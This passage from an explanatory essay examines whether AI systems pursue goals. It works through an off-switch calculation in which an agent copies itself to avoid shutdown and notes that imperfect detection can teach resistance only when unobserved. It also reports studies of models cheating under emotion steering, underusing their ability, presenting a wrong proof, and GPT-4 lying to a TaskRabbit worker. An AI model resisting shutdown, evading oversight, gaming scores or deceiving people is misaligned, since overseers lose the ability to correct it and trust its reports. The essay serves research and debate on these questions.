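| Original example | 0.70 | 0.95 | Prevent it |
| The planner has no model of the switch | 1.00 (by its own reckoning) | 0.95 | Allow it |
| The task ends before anyone would use the switch | 1.00 | 0.95 | Allow it |
| A replacement would finish the job nine times in ten | 0.97 | 0.95 | Allow it |
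| Any resistance makes the score zero | 0.70 | 0 | Allow it |

A planner that doesn't model its off switch overestimates its chances of finishing, so it rates copying itself as a waste of time. A chess engine is in this position. Ignorance of the switch is a poor safeguard for an agent that manages computers, because it will probably learn that people can switch computers off.

Short tasks help because they leave less time for an interruption, but they don't remove the incentive to avoid one while the task lasts. A reader commenting in the Human Progress newsletter discussed a drone programmed to destroy itself at its target. Such a drone still has to survive until it gets there.

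The replacement case shows most clearly that the planner isn't afraid. If another agent will take over, the only drawback to being switched off, for the planner, is the one-in-ten risk that its successor fails. A person who feared death would take little comfort in knowing that a colleague would finish the task.

The last row comes from the Human Progress essay, where Boudry suggests giving an AI goals that apply only while it is running and remain subject to further instructions, perhaps with a clause that sets its reward to zero if it resists shutdown. If the planner scores its own plans with this clause, resistance is never worthwhile. The incentive changes less if developers can only punish the resistance they detect during training. If they catch a fraction *d* of attempts and a caught agent gets nothing, preventing shutdown is worth 0.95 × (1 − *d*), which is more than 0.7 as long as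 they catch fewer than about 26% of attempts. An agent trained under these conditions might learn never to resist, or to resist when nobody is likely to notice.

The AI alignment blogger TurnTrout says that any such result depends on assumptions about how a system turns goals into plans. The assumption here is that the agent lists its options, including unusual ones such as copying itself, and takes the one with the highest expected score. A system that usually handles a task, such as sorting an archive, the way people in its training data did might never consider copying itself.

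### A robot that is unsure what its owner wants

The agent in the example was certain that finishing the task was worth 1. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues asked what would happen if a machine were unsure whether its action was good for the person it served. In their off-switch game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Only the person knows how much the action is worth to her.

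Let *U* be that worth. Acting at once gives the average value of *U*, written E[*U*], and switching off gives 0. If the robot waits, the person will let it continue when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative, so waiting gives E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never lower than E[*U*] or 0.

Russell's coffee-fetching robot illustrates this informally. Suppose the robot assigns a 0.6 probability to fetching coffee being worth +10 to its owner and a 0.4 probability to it being worth −10, perhaps because she would rather it watched her toddler. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting for her decision has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she will stop the robot in the bad case. If she reaches for the switch, the robot learns that this is the bad case, so it has a reason to let her press it. A robot that was certain she wanted coffee would expect 10 whether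 it acted or waited, so it would have no reason to keep the switch working.

The robot accepts being switched off for the sake of the same thing it was trying to achieve, but this depends on the owner knowing what is good for her. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which falls below the 2 from acting at once when she is wrong more than 40% of the time. A robot that is 95% sure she wants coffee gets 9 by acting at once and 9.5 − 10*e* by waiting, so it stops deferring if she errs more than 5% of the time. As the robot learns more about what she wants, she has to be more reliable for it to keep deferring.

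Somebody also has to give the robot this uncertainty about what people want. A designer can write it into the equations of a game, but nobody writes a language model's goals. Even if the model generates text saying it is unsure what you want, that uncertainty may not affect how it acts.

### Drexler on what training selects

Drexler doubts that AI development produces dangerous goals by default, for reasons that don't depend on consciousness. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, and every living animal descends from ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation is fundamental to all animals. Machine learning instead adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors on tasks, and developers keep the designs and training methods that produce useful models. The model's own survival isn't part of the objective. Drexler therefore expects "responsive agency", in which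 a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role and otherwise has no projects of its own.

This is a good argument against expecting an inborn drive to survive, but it doesn't affect the off-switch calculation, in which survival also had no value. Drexler answers that calculation separately, by pointing out that Bostrom's thesis applies only to agents that act on final goals. He complains that people often forget this condition and apply the thesis to anything intelligent enough. A system can reason about a goal, or write a plan for reaching it, without acting on it.

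He thinks people could use even superintelligent AI this way by organising it like a large institution. Some models would draft rival plans and others would criticise them. People would choose a plan, and further models would carry out pieces of it with limited authority and resources. The plans would provide for their own revision, so a change of course wouldn't be an obstacle to them. He says this would reduce the risk but not eliminate it. It also depends on companies keeping people in charge of the choices even when a competitor might move faster by leaving people out.

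In a footnote, Drexler lists ways AI systems could come to pursue goals or preserve themselves. They include reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which a system acts on its surroundings, imitation of the people in its training text, designs that maintain a goal, and economic pressure. He calls the result "contingent agency" because it depends on choices that people could make differently. His title is stronger than his argument, which leaves open the possibility that some AI systems will want things in the functional sense.

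He doesn't conclude that AI is safe, either. Since developers select systems that please people, he expects the main danger to come from systems that succeed in pleasing them. Like Russell, he points to social media algorithms, which he blames for addiction and polarisation. He worries that more capable systems could similarly weaken people's judgment and control over their own lives while giving them what they appear to want.

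### Boudry and Friederich on domesticated machines

Boudry (2025) independently reached similar conclusions in *The Selfish Machine*, an essay about a paper he wrote with Simon Friederich. He says the crucial question about a superintelligent computer is whether it evolved through natural selection, because that process tends to produce selfish creatures. He and Friederich were answering Dan Hendrycks, who thinks competition between AI companies already subjects AI to natural selection. They compare AI development to dog breeding, in which people decide which animals reproduce and choose friendly, obedient ones.

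In an exchange in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, three biologists and AI scholars objected that developers will be able to judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk, but replies that dog breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The reply is partly fair, but a dog that behaves well in front of the breeder usually behaves well elsewhere, and an AI system that can tell when people are testing it might not.

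In the same essay, Boudry distinguishes two things people call goals. An evolved creature has a bundle of drives that it keeps in every situation and that are tied to a sense of self and an impulse to survive. A digital system has narrow, context-dependent targets that include no notion of self. He argues that almost every story of AI domination confuses the two.

The off-switch example is a problem for this distinction. Sorting an archive over one weekend is a narrow target with no impulse to survive, yet the planner still did better by preventing shutdown. A target that ends early or gives way to new instructions would remove that incentive. Boudry does say that AI goals *should* have such limits, but a trained system's goals may not have them. A reader replied to him that agents already pursue goals for about an hour at a time, that this period was doubling roughly every seven months,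 and that agents with fairly stable goals over long periods would soon follow. The reader suggested that if Boudry thinks such agents are uniquely dangerous, he should call for nobody to build them.

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems could acquire drives of their own if they copied themselves and competed without human control, like farm animals going feral. Boudry would ban the release of self-replicating agents. Their paper *The Selfish Machine* treats instrumental convergence as outside its scope, so Boudry's main answer to it is in the later essay about HAL.

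### Intelligence without a will to dominate

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, holds a simpler version of this view. *The Selfish Machine* credits him and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador with the argument that AI has no reason to develop human-like drives for dominance, because it isn't a product of natural selection. Pinker agrees, and in a passage reproduced in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), he accused people who fear AI of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. The introduction to his essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes him as saying that despots and serial killers result from natural selection acting on hormone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate.

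Cleverness alone very probably doesn't produce a lust for power. But a commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* reasonably complained that Pinker had missed the argument he was attacking. The agent that copied itself to another computer didn't enjoy power or want to dominate anyone.

Pinker also says that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself". Bostrom agrees that goals are separate from intelligence. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, and he uses it to argue that a very intelligent AI might have a goal that is bad for people. And if intelligence is the ability to find new means, a more intelligent system will find more ways around obstacles, possibly including its own off switch.

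Boudry repeats Pinker's joke that an advanced intelligence without the urge to conquer already exists, namely women. He adds in a footnote that women also have a strong instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone tamper with their goals in life. The footnote is more relevant than the joke, because the worry about the off switch requires only that an AI resist correction as most people would, not that it behave like a conqueror.

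### From one off switch to control of the world

A system that avoids one shutdown has done far less than take power over humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examined the leading defences of instrumental convergence and concluded that none supports a version strong enough to imply that a system would seek such power.

The archive agent shows how large the gap is. Suppose it could also try to seize control of the company, with a 50% chance that people would defeat the attempt and switch it off. Trying would be worth at most 0.5, less than the 0.7 it gets by doing nothing. Copying itself quietly is still the best option, and the agent has no use for more power once the archive is in order. Seizing control would be the best option only if the agent were almost sure to succeed and more resources would always further its goal.

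Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to meet both conditions. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that has no passionate wish to be rid of humanity but cares about many strange things, some of which it can never have enough of. Such an AI would prefer not to share the universe. This conclusion follows fairly naturally from the description, so the dispute is mostly about whether AI will fit it. In a critique of the book, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that an AI with very alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter.

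Other subgoals on the usual list need their own arguments. Many people expect an AI to protect its goals from change, because an agent that wants paperclips will get fewer of them if someone changes its goal. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue that an agent doesn't have to keep its goals to be good at choosing the means to them. A man who gives up on learning the piano and then sells his piano isn't failing to take the means to his goal, because he no longer has that goal.

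Arepo goes further and calls instrumental convergence incoherent in an October 2026 essay. Arepo argues that people have used the term so loosely that it may never have predicted anything, that on the best interpretation its predictions have been poor, and that predictions people make before they have any data usually fail. Arepo warns that this isn't an expert's view and that it rests on 200 to 300 hours of recent study. The charge of incoherence seems too strong, since the off-switch calculation is coherent. But the calculation shows only what a certain kind of planner would do, and Arepo is right that this is a weak basis for confident forecasts about systems that may plan differently.

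Planning differently doesn't always make a system safer. *Misguided power-seeking* (Taylor, 2026) suggests that a model might seek power because it has learned to play a character who does, or because training rewarded similar behaviour. It might be excellent at hacking but bad at judging whether a given hack is useful. It could then do serious damage while following a plan that couldn't work, so proving that it would be irrational for the model to seize power would provide little reassurance.

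### Soares on long tasks

Soares gives a reason to think that capable systems will pursue goals whether or not anyone intends it. By "want" he means roughly functional goal pursuit, which he illustrates with an example from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to say so if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

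Soares then argues that long tasks require this kind of behaviour. Someone who runs a year of experiments can't write down every step in advance, because each result changes what to do next, and a plan that covered every possible result would be impossibly large. The system has to notice each surprise, deal with it and return to the same target. If it changed targets after each surprise, it would rarely finish anything. He adds, with less argument, that the target needn't be the one its developers trained it on or asked for. When they try to shut it down, he expects it to treat them as another obstacle.

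The first step is convincing, at least for tasks in the real world. One commenter objected that the rest depends on changing the meaning of "want". If a model wants something only in the sense that it pursues whatever the prompt asks for, people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk depend on a system that people can't redirect and that undermines their tests. Another commenter argued that if a chess program counts as wanting to win, we can't infer anything about danger from wanting, and if it doesn't, a system can make excellent long plans without wanting.

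Soares could answer the second objection by saying that wanting comes in degrees, and he does say that a chess program has a little of it. The first objection is harder to answer. A good contractor works around bad weather and late deliveries for months, but stops at once when the client cancels the project. His willingness to stop doesn't make him worse at long projects. An AI could in principle work around setbacks and still stop when told to, if its training taught it to treat instructions differently from setbacks.

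*The Problem*, a longer statement of the case that Soares wrote with Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), lists goal-oriented behaviour and the pursuit of wrong goals as separate claims. This is clearer because someone can accept the first and doubt the second. Anyone who makes either claim also needs to explain how a real system would acquire the tendency. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* makes this point about a related argument, saying that mathematical principles can't change an irrational creature by themselves. A system might acquire the tendency if it notices its own inconsistencies and has a reason to correct them.

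### Claims that experiments could settle

Researchers can test whether persistence and resistance to correction increase together by giving several models the same long task and interrupting it in two ways. In some runs a file would be missing or a program would crash, and in others the user would tell the agent to stop. If Soares is right, models that are better at working around crashes should also be more likely to work around the instruction to stop. If his critics are right, the models that handle crashes best could still stop every time the user tells them to.

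Researchers can also test why an agent resists shutdown. A planner like the one in the archive example should stop resisting once it learns that a capable replacement will finish the job. A model imitating a character who is afraid to die might still plead for its life. Boudry claims that models resist because experimenters put them in melodramatic stories about their own deletion. If so, the resistance should disappear when researchers present the same facts in a dull memo. Researchers have also directly tested his claim that current models are indifferent to shutdown.

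Drexler's claim about defaults is harder to test, because companies decide what counts as a default. If they train more models by letting them act in realistic surroundings for long periods, the conditions he lists as exceptions will become normal. He would then predict that these models pursue goals of their own more often than models trained only to answer questions, and researchers can check whether they do.

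Experiments cannot yet settle some of the other claims. No test on present systems can show what a superintelligence would do if it were certain to win. Whether instrumental convergence is incoherent is a question about definitions, but its predictions can be tested once its supporters state them in advance.

One of Soares's critics gave a 70% chance that, by December 2025, AI would write novels that readers liked at least as often as a randomly chosen novel from an American bookshop. He expected AI to manage such long tasks without having general goals that carried over between situations. Another commenter replied that he had defined success at novels precisely but had not said how to recognise the absence of general goals, which was what they disagreed about. To find out whether skill and wanting go together, researchers need a way to measure wanting separately from skill.

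## Measuring goal pursuit in language models

One way to test whether a machine pursues a goal is to check whether assuming that goal helps us predict the machine's behaviour better than guessing at random. If it does, the goal explains some of that behaviour. The test uses only what the machine observes, what it does and what happens as a result, so we don't have to decide first whether the machine feels anything.

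### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Building on Dennett's intentional stance, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a numerical measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. In their example, a mouse can move left or right, and cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on. If it always moves towards the cheese, it seems to be pursuing it. The measure is most useful when the mouse moves towards the cheese only some of the time.

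The calculation starts with a guess about the goal, written as a utility *u*. Here, getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. The guess then gives a forecast of how likely the mouse is to take action *d* in situation *s*:

π(*d* | *s*) = exp(β × *u*(*d*, *s*)) / Σ exp(β × *u*(*d*′, *s*))

The sum covers every action *d*′ that the mouse could take. The number β is how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. If β is 0, the forecast treats all actions as equally likely, and as β grows, it puts more and more weight on the action that gets the cheese. The score for a single decision with *n* possible actions is

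*G* = max over β of E[log₂ π(*d* | *s*) − log₂(1/*n*)]

Here E is an average over what the mouse does, and "max over β" means using the β that makes the forecast most accurate. The second logarithm is the accuracy of a blind guess, so *G* is the forecast's improvement over guessing. With base-2 logarithms, *G* is in bits, and one bit is the information in one toss of a fair coin.

Suppose an agent picks the better of two actions 90% of the time. The most accurate forecast gives that action a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, while a blind guess gives each 0.5. The score is

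0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits

| How often the agent picks the better action | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% (random choice) | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |

MacDermott and colleagues calculate 0.19 for the 80% case because they use natural logarithms. An agent that picks the *worse* action 90% of the time also scores 0.53 bits, since avoiding the cheese that consistently is also unlikely to happen by chance.

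Scores for separate decisions add up. If an agent makes ten such choices and nine match the cheese forecast, that record is about 40 times as likely under the forecast as under coin tossing. Long tasks can therefore provide much stronger evidence of a goal than short ones.

The score depends on the goal that the researcher assumed. If the cheese is on the left half the time, a mouse that finds it 90% of the time scores 0.53 for "get the cheese" and 0 for "go left". But if the researcher always puts the cheese on the left, both goals score 0.53, and she can't tell which one the mouse is pursuing unless she moves the cheese. Developers face the same problem when a model behaves well in every test they have run.

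MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any goal that its actions can't affect. A chess engine that can only output moves scores zero for staying switched on, because its moves don't affect whether it stays on. This agrees with the earlier argument that such an engine won't defend itself. The score could change if somebody let the engine run commands.

The measure is useless if researchers may choose any goal they like. A program that always gives the same output to the same input gets the highest possible score for the goal of producing exactly those outputs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that we would learn little from scoring a language model on the text it writes. The goal has to concern something beyond the actions themselves, such as whether the cheese gets eaten or whether a file ends up in the right folder. A low score is only weak evidence that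 a system has no goals, because it might be pursuing one that nobody measured.

They tried the method only on small simulated worlds, and calculating the score may be impractical for anything much larger. In one world, an agent had to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the area, the agent's score for reaching it fell, because more ways of behaving would now succeed and success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the area. The score stayed high when they instead measured it for whichever goal best fitted the agent's behaviour. The agent always headed for the nearest squares of the area, so its behaviour was better predicted by a narrower goal than the one its designers had set.

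### Models that don't use all their ability

The score mixes pursuit with skill. A mouse with a poor sense of smell might head for the cheese as well as it can and still go the right way only 60% of the time, which earns it almost nothing. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what its own abilities would allow:

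goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

In an invented example, a model has to stack two blocks into the tallest tower it can. Picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average. The model could reach 17 cm if it fully used its abilities, but it reaches 16.5 cm. Its score is the 1.5 cm it gained over random picking divided by the 2 cm it could have gained, or 0.75. A model that is worse at measuring blocks might be able to reach only 16 cm, but it would score 1 if it reached that height.

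To estimate each model's full ability, Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of a task separately. In one task, models built a tower from blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. Each measurement of a block had a random error of about a tenth of its height, so a careful model would measure each block several times. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall a tower the model would build if it made errors of that size in the full task.

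In another task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers, while the software sometimes replaced its move with a random one or interrupted it with a Wikipedia passage. The last task combined all of this with the noisy measurements. The researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks.

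Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking them.

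The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. That order also roughly matched how far they got when a tower kept falling down and they could either rebuild it or give up. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it built worse towers than it could have.

This is some evidence against the idea that an AI will use its full capabilities to do whatever it is told, but the shortfall has more than one possible explanation. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model trained that way could measure each block only once because it is trading tower height for speed. It would then score low on the goal in the prompt while pursuing a mixture of goals quite effectively.

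The method also assumes that a model gives a short subtask its full effort, and every task took place in the same world of blocks. The researchers left out models that reason at length before answering, because these kept making up the software's replies. Newer models have since replaced all eight models tested, so the scores are out of date. The formula would work just as well on the newer models, but only for goals written into the prompt.

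### Reading a model's map of a maze

A model that takes a wrong turn in a maze may be heading for the exit with a mistaken picture of the maze, or it may not be heading for the exit at all. It is often impossible to tell which from behaviour alone. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues studied both the behaviour and the internal workings of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model whose internals anyone can inspect. The model received a maze as text, with the whole layout visible, and had to reach a marked square by choosing one step at a time.

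The researchers ran the model ten times on each of 300 mazes. About 97% of its steps were on a shortest route in the smallest mazes (7 squares by 7), compared with 79% in the largest (15 by 15). It made no mistakes in mazes without inner walls, and about two-thirds of its steps were right in the most tangled ones. Rotating a maze, reflecting it or swapping the start with the finish made no significant difference. The model changed its steps to still reach the finish, as the definition of functional goal pursuit requires.

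Arghal and colleagues then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted steps were towards the key. In a third set of mazes, two routes were equally short and one of them passed a useless key. The model collected the key about two thirds of the time, while an agent indifferent to the key would collect it about half the time. They suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys in games are worth having, and that the prompt didn't always override this.

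They examined the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They trained a small separate network, called a probe, to guess from these numbers what was in each square of the maze. The probe was right about 70% of the time. Its reconstruction of the walls was blurry, but on average it placed the model and the goal less than two steps from their true positions, even in the largest mazes.

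On average, 58% of the steps that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct on this decoded map. That fits an agent that pursues the goal with a faulty map, though some of the matches must be luck, since there are only four directions and two of them are often equally good. The researchers used a second probe to predict the model's next steps. After the model had reasoned about its move, this probe predicted the next step correctly 66% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, its accuracy was only 42%, but it could predict a little further ahead, getting the first five steps all correct in 7% of cases, against about 0.1% for guessing.

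A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. To test for use, Arghal and colleagues replaced some activations with ones from a maze in which the model or the goal was elsewhere. The model's choices changed only when they did this at every layer at once, and only at a few places in the text. Changing a single layer at the places where the probe had read the map had no effect on the choices. They conclude that they haven't yet shown that the map causes the moves. Representing the goal square also doesn't establish that the model is pursuing it, because a model asked only to describe the maze would need to represent the square too.

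### Emotion concepts that change what a model does

Anthropic researchers came closer to showing cause in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Sofroniew et al., 2026), a study of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) reports that the Anthropic team started from stories the model had written about 171 emotions, such as desperation and calm. For each emotion, they found a direction in the model's activations, which is a pattern of higher and lower numbers that goes with that emotion in the stories. Related emotions had similar patterns, and the patterns differed mainly in how pleasant and how intense the emotions were, which is also how psychologists often arrange human emotions.

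They then added or subtracted these patterns while the model was working, a technique called steering. Adding desperation or subtracting calm made the model more likely to cheat on a task by exploiting a loophole in the scoring. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes that steering also changed the model's preferences.

Steering is better evidence of causation than a correlation is. If the desperation pattern appeared before the model cheated, a hard task might have caused both the pattern and the cheating. When researchers add the pattern and leave the task unchanged, any change in the rate of cheating has to come from what they added. The same reasoning applies to the experiment that used an electric current to make rats eat.

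As with the rats, these findings leave open what the model feels, if anything. The researchers recorded activations, choices and text, all of which a model could produce with or without experience. They also found that the pattern for an emotion becomes active when that emotion is relevant at that point in the text, whether the situation is the model's own, a user's or a fictional character's. So the desperation pattern doesn't show that the model itself is desperate, even in a purely functional sense. *Functional Emotion Without Character* therefore treats the findings as evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete artificial emotions.

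A person could still count the results as weak evidence of feeling, but only by relying on a theory of consciousness. Chandaria and colleagues group these theories by what consciousness is supposed to depend on: a system's behaviour or computations, the physical cause and effect inside it, or a living body and its interactions with its surroundings. Steering provides evidence about computation and behaviour, so someone who thinks the right computations are enough for experience might become slightly more confident that Claude feels something, while someone who thinks experience needs a living body has no reason to change their mind.

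Peiris, a cosmologist at Cambridge, doubts that the patterns represent emotion. People describe situations in emotional language, so a pattern that appears with desperation in stories may stand for something like "few options left and no way forward". She finds support in Anthropic's own report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one episode, when the model was asked to prove something unprovable, the desperation pattern rose while it tried, fell when it settled on a trick, and was replaced by patterns for hope and satisfaction as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris thinks satisfaction with a wrong proof is odd if the patterns are emotions, but natural if they represent the situation, because the work seemed finished.

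This episode is weaker evidence than she suggests, because people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong. Another of her observations is harder to dismiss. Adding the desperation pattern made Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheat more, but its writing stayed composed. Subtracting the calm pattern also made it cheat more, but in visibly agitated prose, with interjections in capital letters. If the patterns were functional emotions, we would expect desperation to show in the writing too. As a test, she proposes measuring the emotion patterns during episodes in which the model hid what it was doing. If they stay flat while other patterns related to concealment are active, then something other than the 171 emotions drives the concealment.

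The answer affects how well monitoring would work. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms*, a commentary from a Stanford laboratory, suggests that "a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention" could be useful for language models. If Peiris is right, a monitor for desperation would catch some bad behaviour but miss some of the most worrying kind. Both readings concern what the patterns do and don't require the model to feel anything.

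The findings are also less directly about wanting than they may seem, because desperation isn't a goal. In these experiments, it changed how the model carried out a task someone else had set, much as the hidden faces changed how much thirsty students drank but didn't cause their thirst.

### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Dennett held that several descriptions of a system can be equally good if each predicts it well. On that view, they say, a score can only measure how well the system fits the model a researcher chose to describe it with, not a property of the system.

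Much of their case concerns what counts as a single goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger, and it might want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. A tennis player may be trying to win, or to win by a wide margin. One can always add another detail to the description of a goal, and the behaviour so far will often fit the description with or without it.

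An experimenter can answer some of these questions by changing the situation, such as by swapping the cheese for a yellow sponge or feeding the mouse first. She will never rule out every alternative, but she may not need to. For a language model agent that manages servers, it matters a great deal whether the agent is trying to finish the job or to finish it unless told to stop, and telling it to stop can distinguish the two. It matters much less whether its goal is to sort the archive or to sort the archive on a Tuesday.

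Rajcic and Søgaard also describe mice for which the measure seems to fail. If there is no cheese, or if both directions lead into the same black hole, wandering at random is as good as any other strategy, so every mouse behaves optimally. MacDermott and colleagues' score is zero in these cases, which seems right, since a mouse whose choices make no difference gives no evidence of aiming at anything. Rajcic and Søgaard partly accept this, but reply that it depends on how one sets up the model.

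Their example with two mice is more damaging. If both mice want the cheese and each watches the other, one may walk away from it as a bluff. Predicting either mouse then requires a model of what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. MacDermott and colleagues' method describes one agent in surroundings that don't respond strategically. Language model agents often deal with people and other agents, so this limits the score's use outside a laboratory.

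They are just as doubtful about looking for goals inside a model. Two systems could pursue the same goal through quite different mechanisms, so there may be no common feature to find. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and used another program to predict each network's task from its weights. The program did no better than chance. This is a good reason not to expect a goal to have a standard signature, but it is weak evidence against the maze study, because Arghal and colleagues trained their probes on the activations of one model while it was working, not on the weights of many different models.

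Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research on mice whose brain cells keep track of progress through a task without representing the final goal. If that is possible, a researcher who finds no goal represented in a model could be wrong to conclude that it has none. The chess program that kept bringing its queen out early was a similar case.

The general claim about objectivity is partly right. A system has no single score for goal-directedness, because each score is for a particular goal, set of actions and range of situations. But two researchers who agree on those should get the same score, whatever they think about minds. A car's speed likewise depends on what it is measured against, but can still be measured objectively. To test step 2 of the reassurance, it is enough to find one goal that predicts an unfeeling system's behaviour well in new situations.

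Rajcic and Søgaard still accept the measures as useful tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use them where those assumptions hold. They propose putting systems into realistic simulations and watching how behaviour develops, including whether a system persists when something changes. Researchers could also study functional goal pursuit this way, and it may work better than the existing measures for agents that work in groups.

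### Where a model's goal comes from

A goal can come from the prompt, as when a user asks a model to build the tallest tower. It can also be a disposition from training, such as a tendency to give short answers across many tasks, whether or not anyone asks for them. A stable goal, by contrast, would be a particular outcome that the model works towards across different conversations and tasks, adjusting its methods each time, even when the prompt asks for something else.

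There is good evidence that models pursue goals given in the prompt. GPT-OSS-20B found its way through rotated and reflected mazes and fetched keys when it needed them, and the best models in the block tasks used nearly all their ability. These systems therefore have goals in the functional sense. One of Soares's critics pointed out that a new prompt can replace such a goal, but this works only if the model accepts the new instruction.

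There is also fair evidence that models acquire dispositions in training. The model tended to collect the useless key even though the prompt gave it no reason to, and it sometimes took a longer route as a result. Peiris reports that the emotion patterns arise when the model learns from human writing, before any safety training. Everitt and colleagues found that models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that how fully a model uses its abilities is partly a lasting trait. But a model can have a lasting tendency to try hard without having a lasting goal, just as a diligent employee can work for a hospital one year and a casino the next.

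None of these studies shows that a current model has a stable goal of its own, but they weren't designed to find one, so the missing evidence mostly reflects a lack of testing. Everitt and colleagues say they measured only the goal in the prompt, and Arghal and colleagues studied one small model in one kind of maze. Misbehaviour in tests and in ordinary use may be more informative, if researchers can work out what caused it.

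Researchers could test directly whether the model wants keys by making the detour longer and counting how many extra steps it will take for a key it can't use. They could also put useless keys into very different tasks, such as a text adventure or a shopping list, and tell the model to ignore them. If the model pursues keys less when the detour is longer or when someone says the key is worthless, the behavior is a habit picked up from stories about games. If it keeps finding new ways to get keys, against instructions and even as this increasingly disrupts its task, then assuming that it wants keys would be the best way to predict what it will do next, and its developers would have to plan for that whether or not it enjoys having them.

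## Reported misbehaviour explained with and without wants

Journalists reporting on AI misbehaviour usually give the model a motive. They might write that it lied because it wanted to get past a security check, or that it avoided shutdown because it wanted to live. Sceptics describe the same behaviour without the motive. Since both sides often agree about what the model did, deciding between their accounts requires asking what it would have done in different circumstances.

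### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

Before OpenAI released its model GPT-4 in March 2023, a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center tested it for dangerous abilities. The historian Yuval Noah Harari made one episode from those tests famous. As he told it on American television in autumn 2024, GPT-4 couldn't solve a captcha, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out robots. So it asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for small jobs, to solve it. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Harari concluded that AI could already manipulate people.

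Amanda Gefter, writing in Quanta Magazine in April 2026, called this story "wildly misleading". She had gone back to the Center's transcripts, which show that GPT-4 had a good deal of human help. The researchers pointed it towards TaskRabbit and helped with steps it couldn't carry out alone. Four days after publication, the magazine corrected its description of how people had guided the model.

The explanation with wants is that GPT-4 wanted the captcha solved and lied because the truth would have made that less likely. Some of its output fits this explanation. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4, the testers prompted the model to reason aloud, and it wrote "I should not reveal that I am a robot" before it made up an excuse.

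The explanation without wants is that GPT-4 was continuing a conversation. It had learned from human writing, in which people often make an excuse when asked an awkward question. The researchers had already given it the task and suggested hiring someone, so it only had to write the next line.

One conversation can't show which account is better, but many slightly different ones could. If the worker says he is happy to help robots, a system aiming to get the captcha solved no longer has a reason to lie, while a system reproducing a familiar kind of scene might lie anyway. If the worker doesn't believe the excuse, a system with a goal should try something else, such as offering more money or hiring another worker. Researchers would have to run each version many times and count the results, since any single reply might be a fluke.

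The help GPT-4 received mainly weakens Harari's suggestion that it showed initiative. It has less bearing on whether GPT-4 pursued a goal, because a goal given in a prompt is still a goal in the functional sense. Gefter concludes that today's systems show no evidence of having developed their *own* goals or desires, which is a narrower claim than saying they have no goals.

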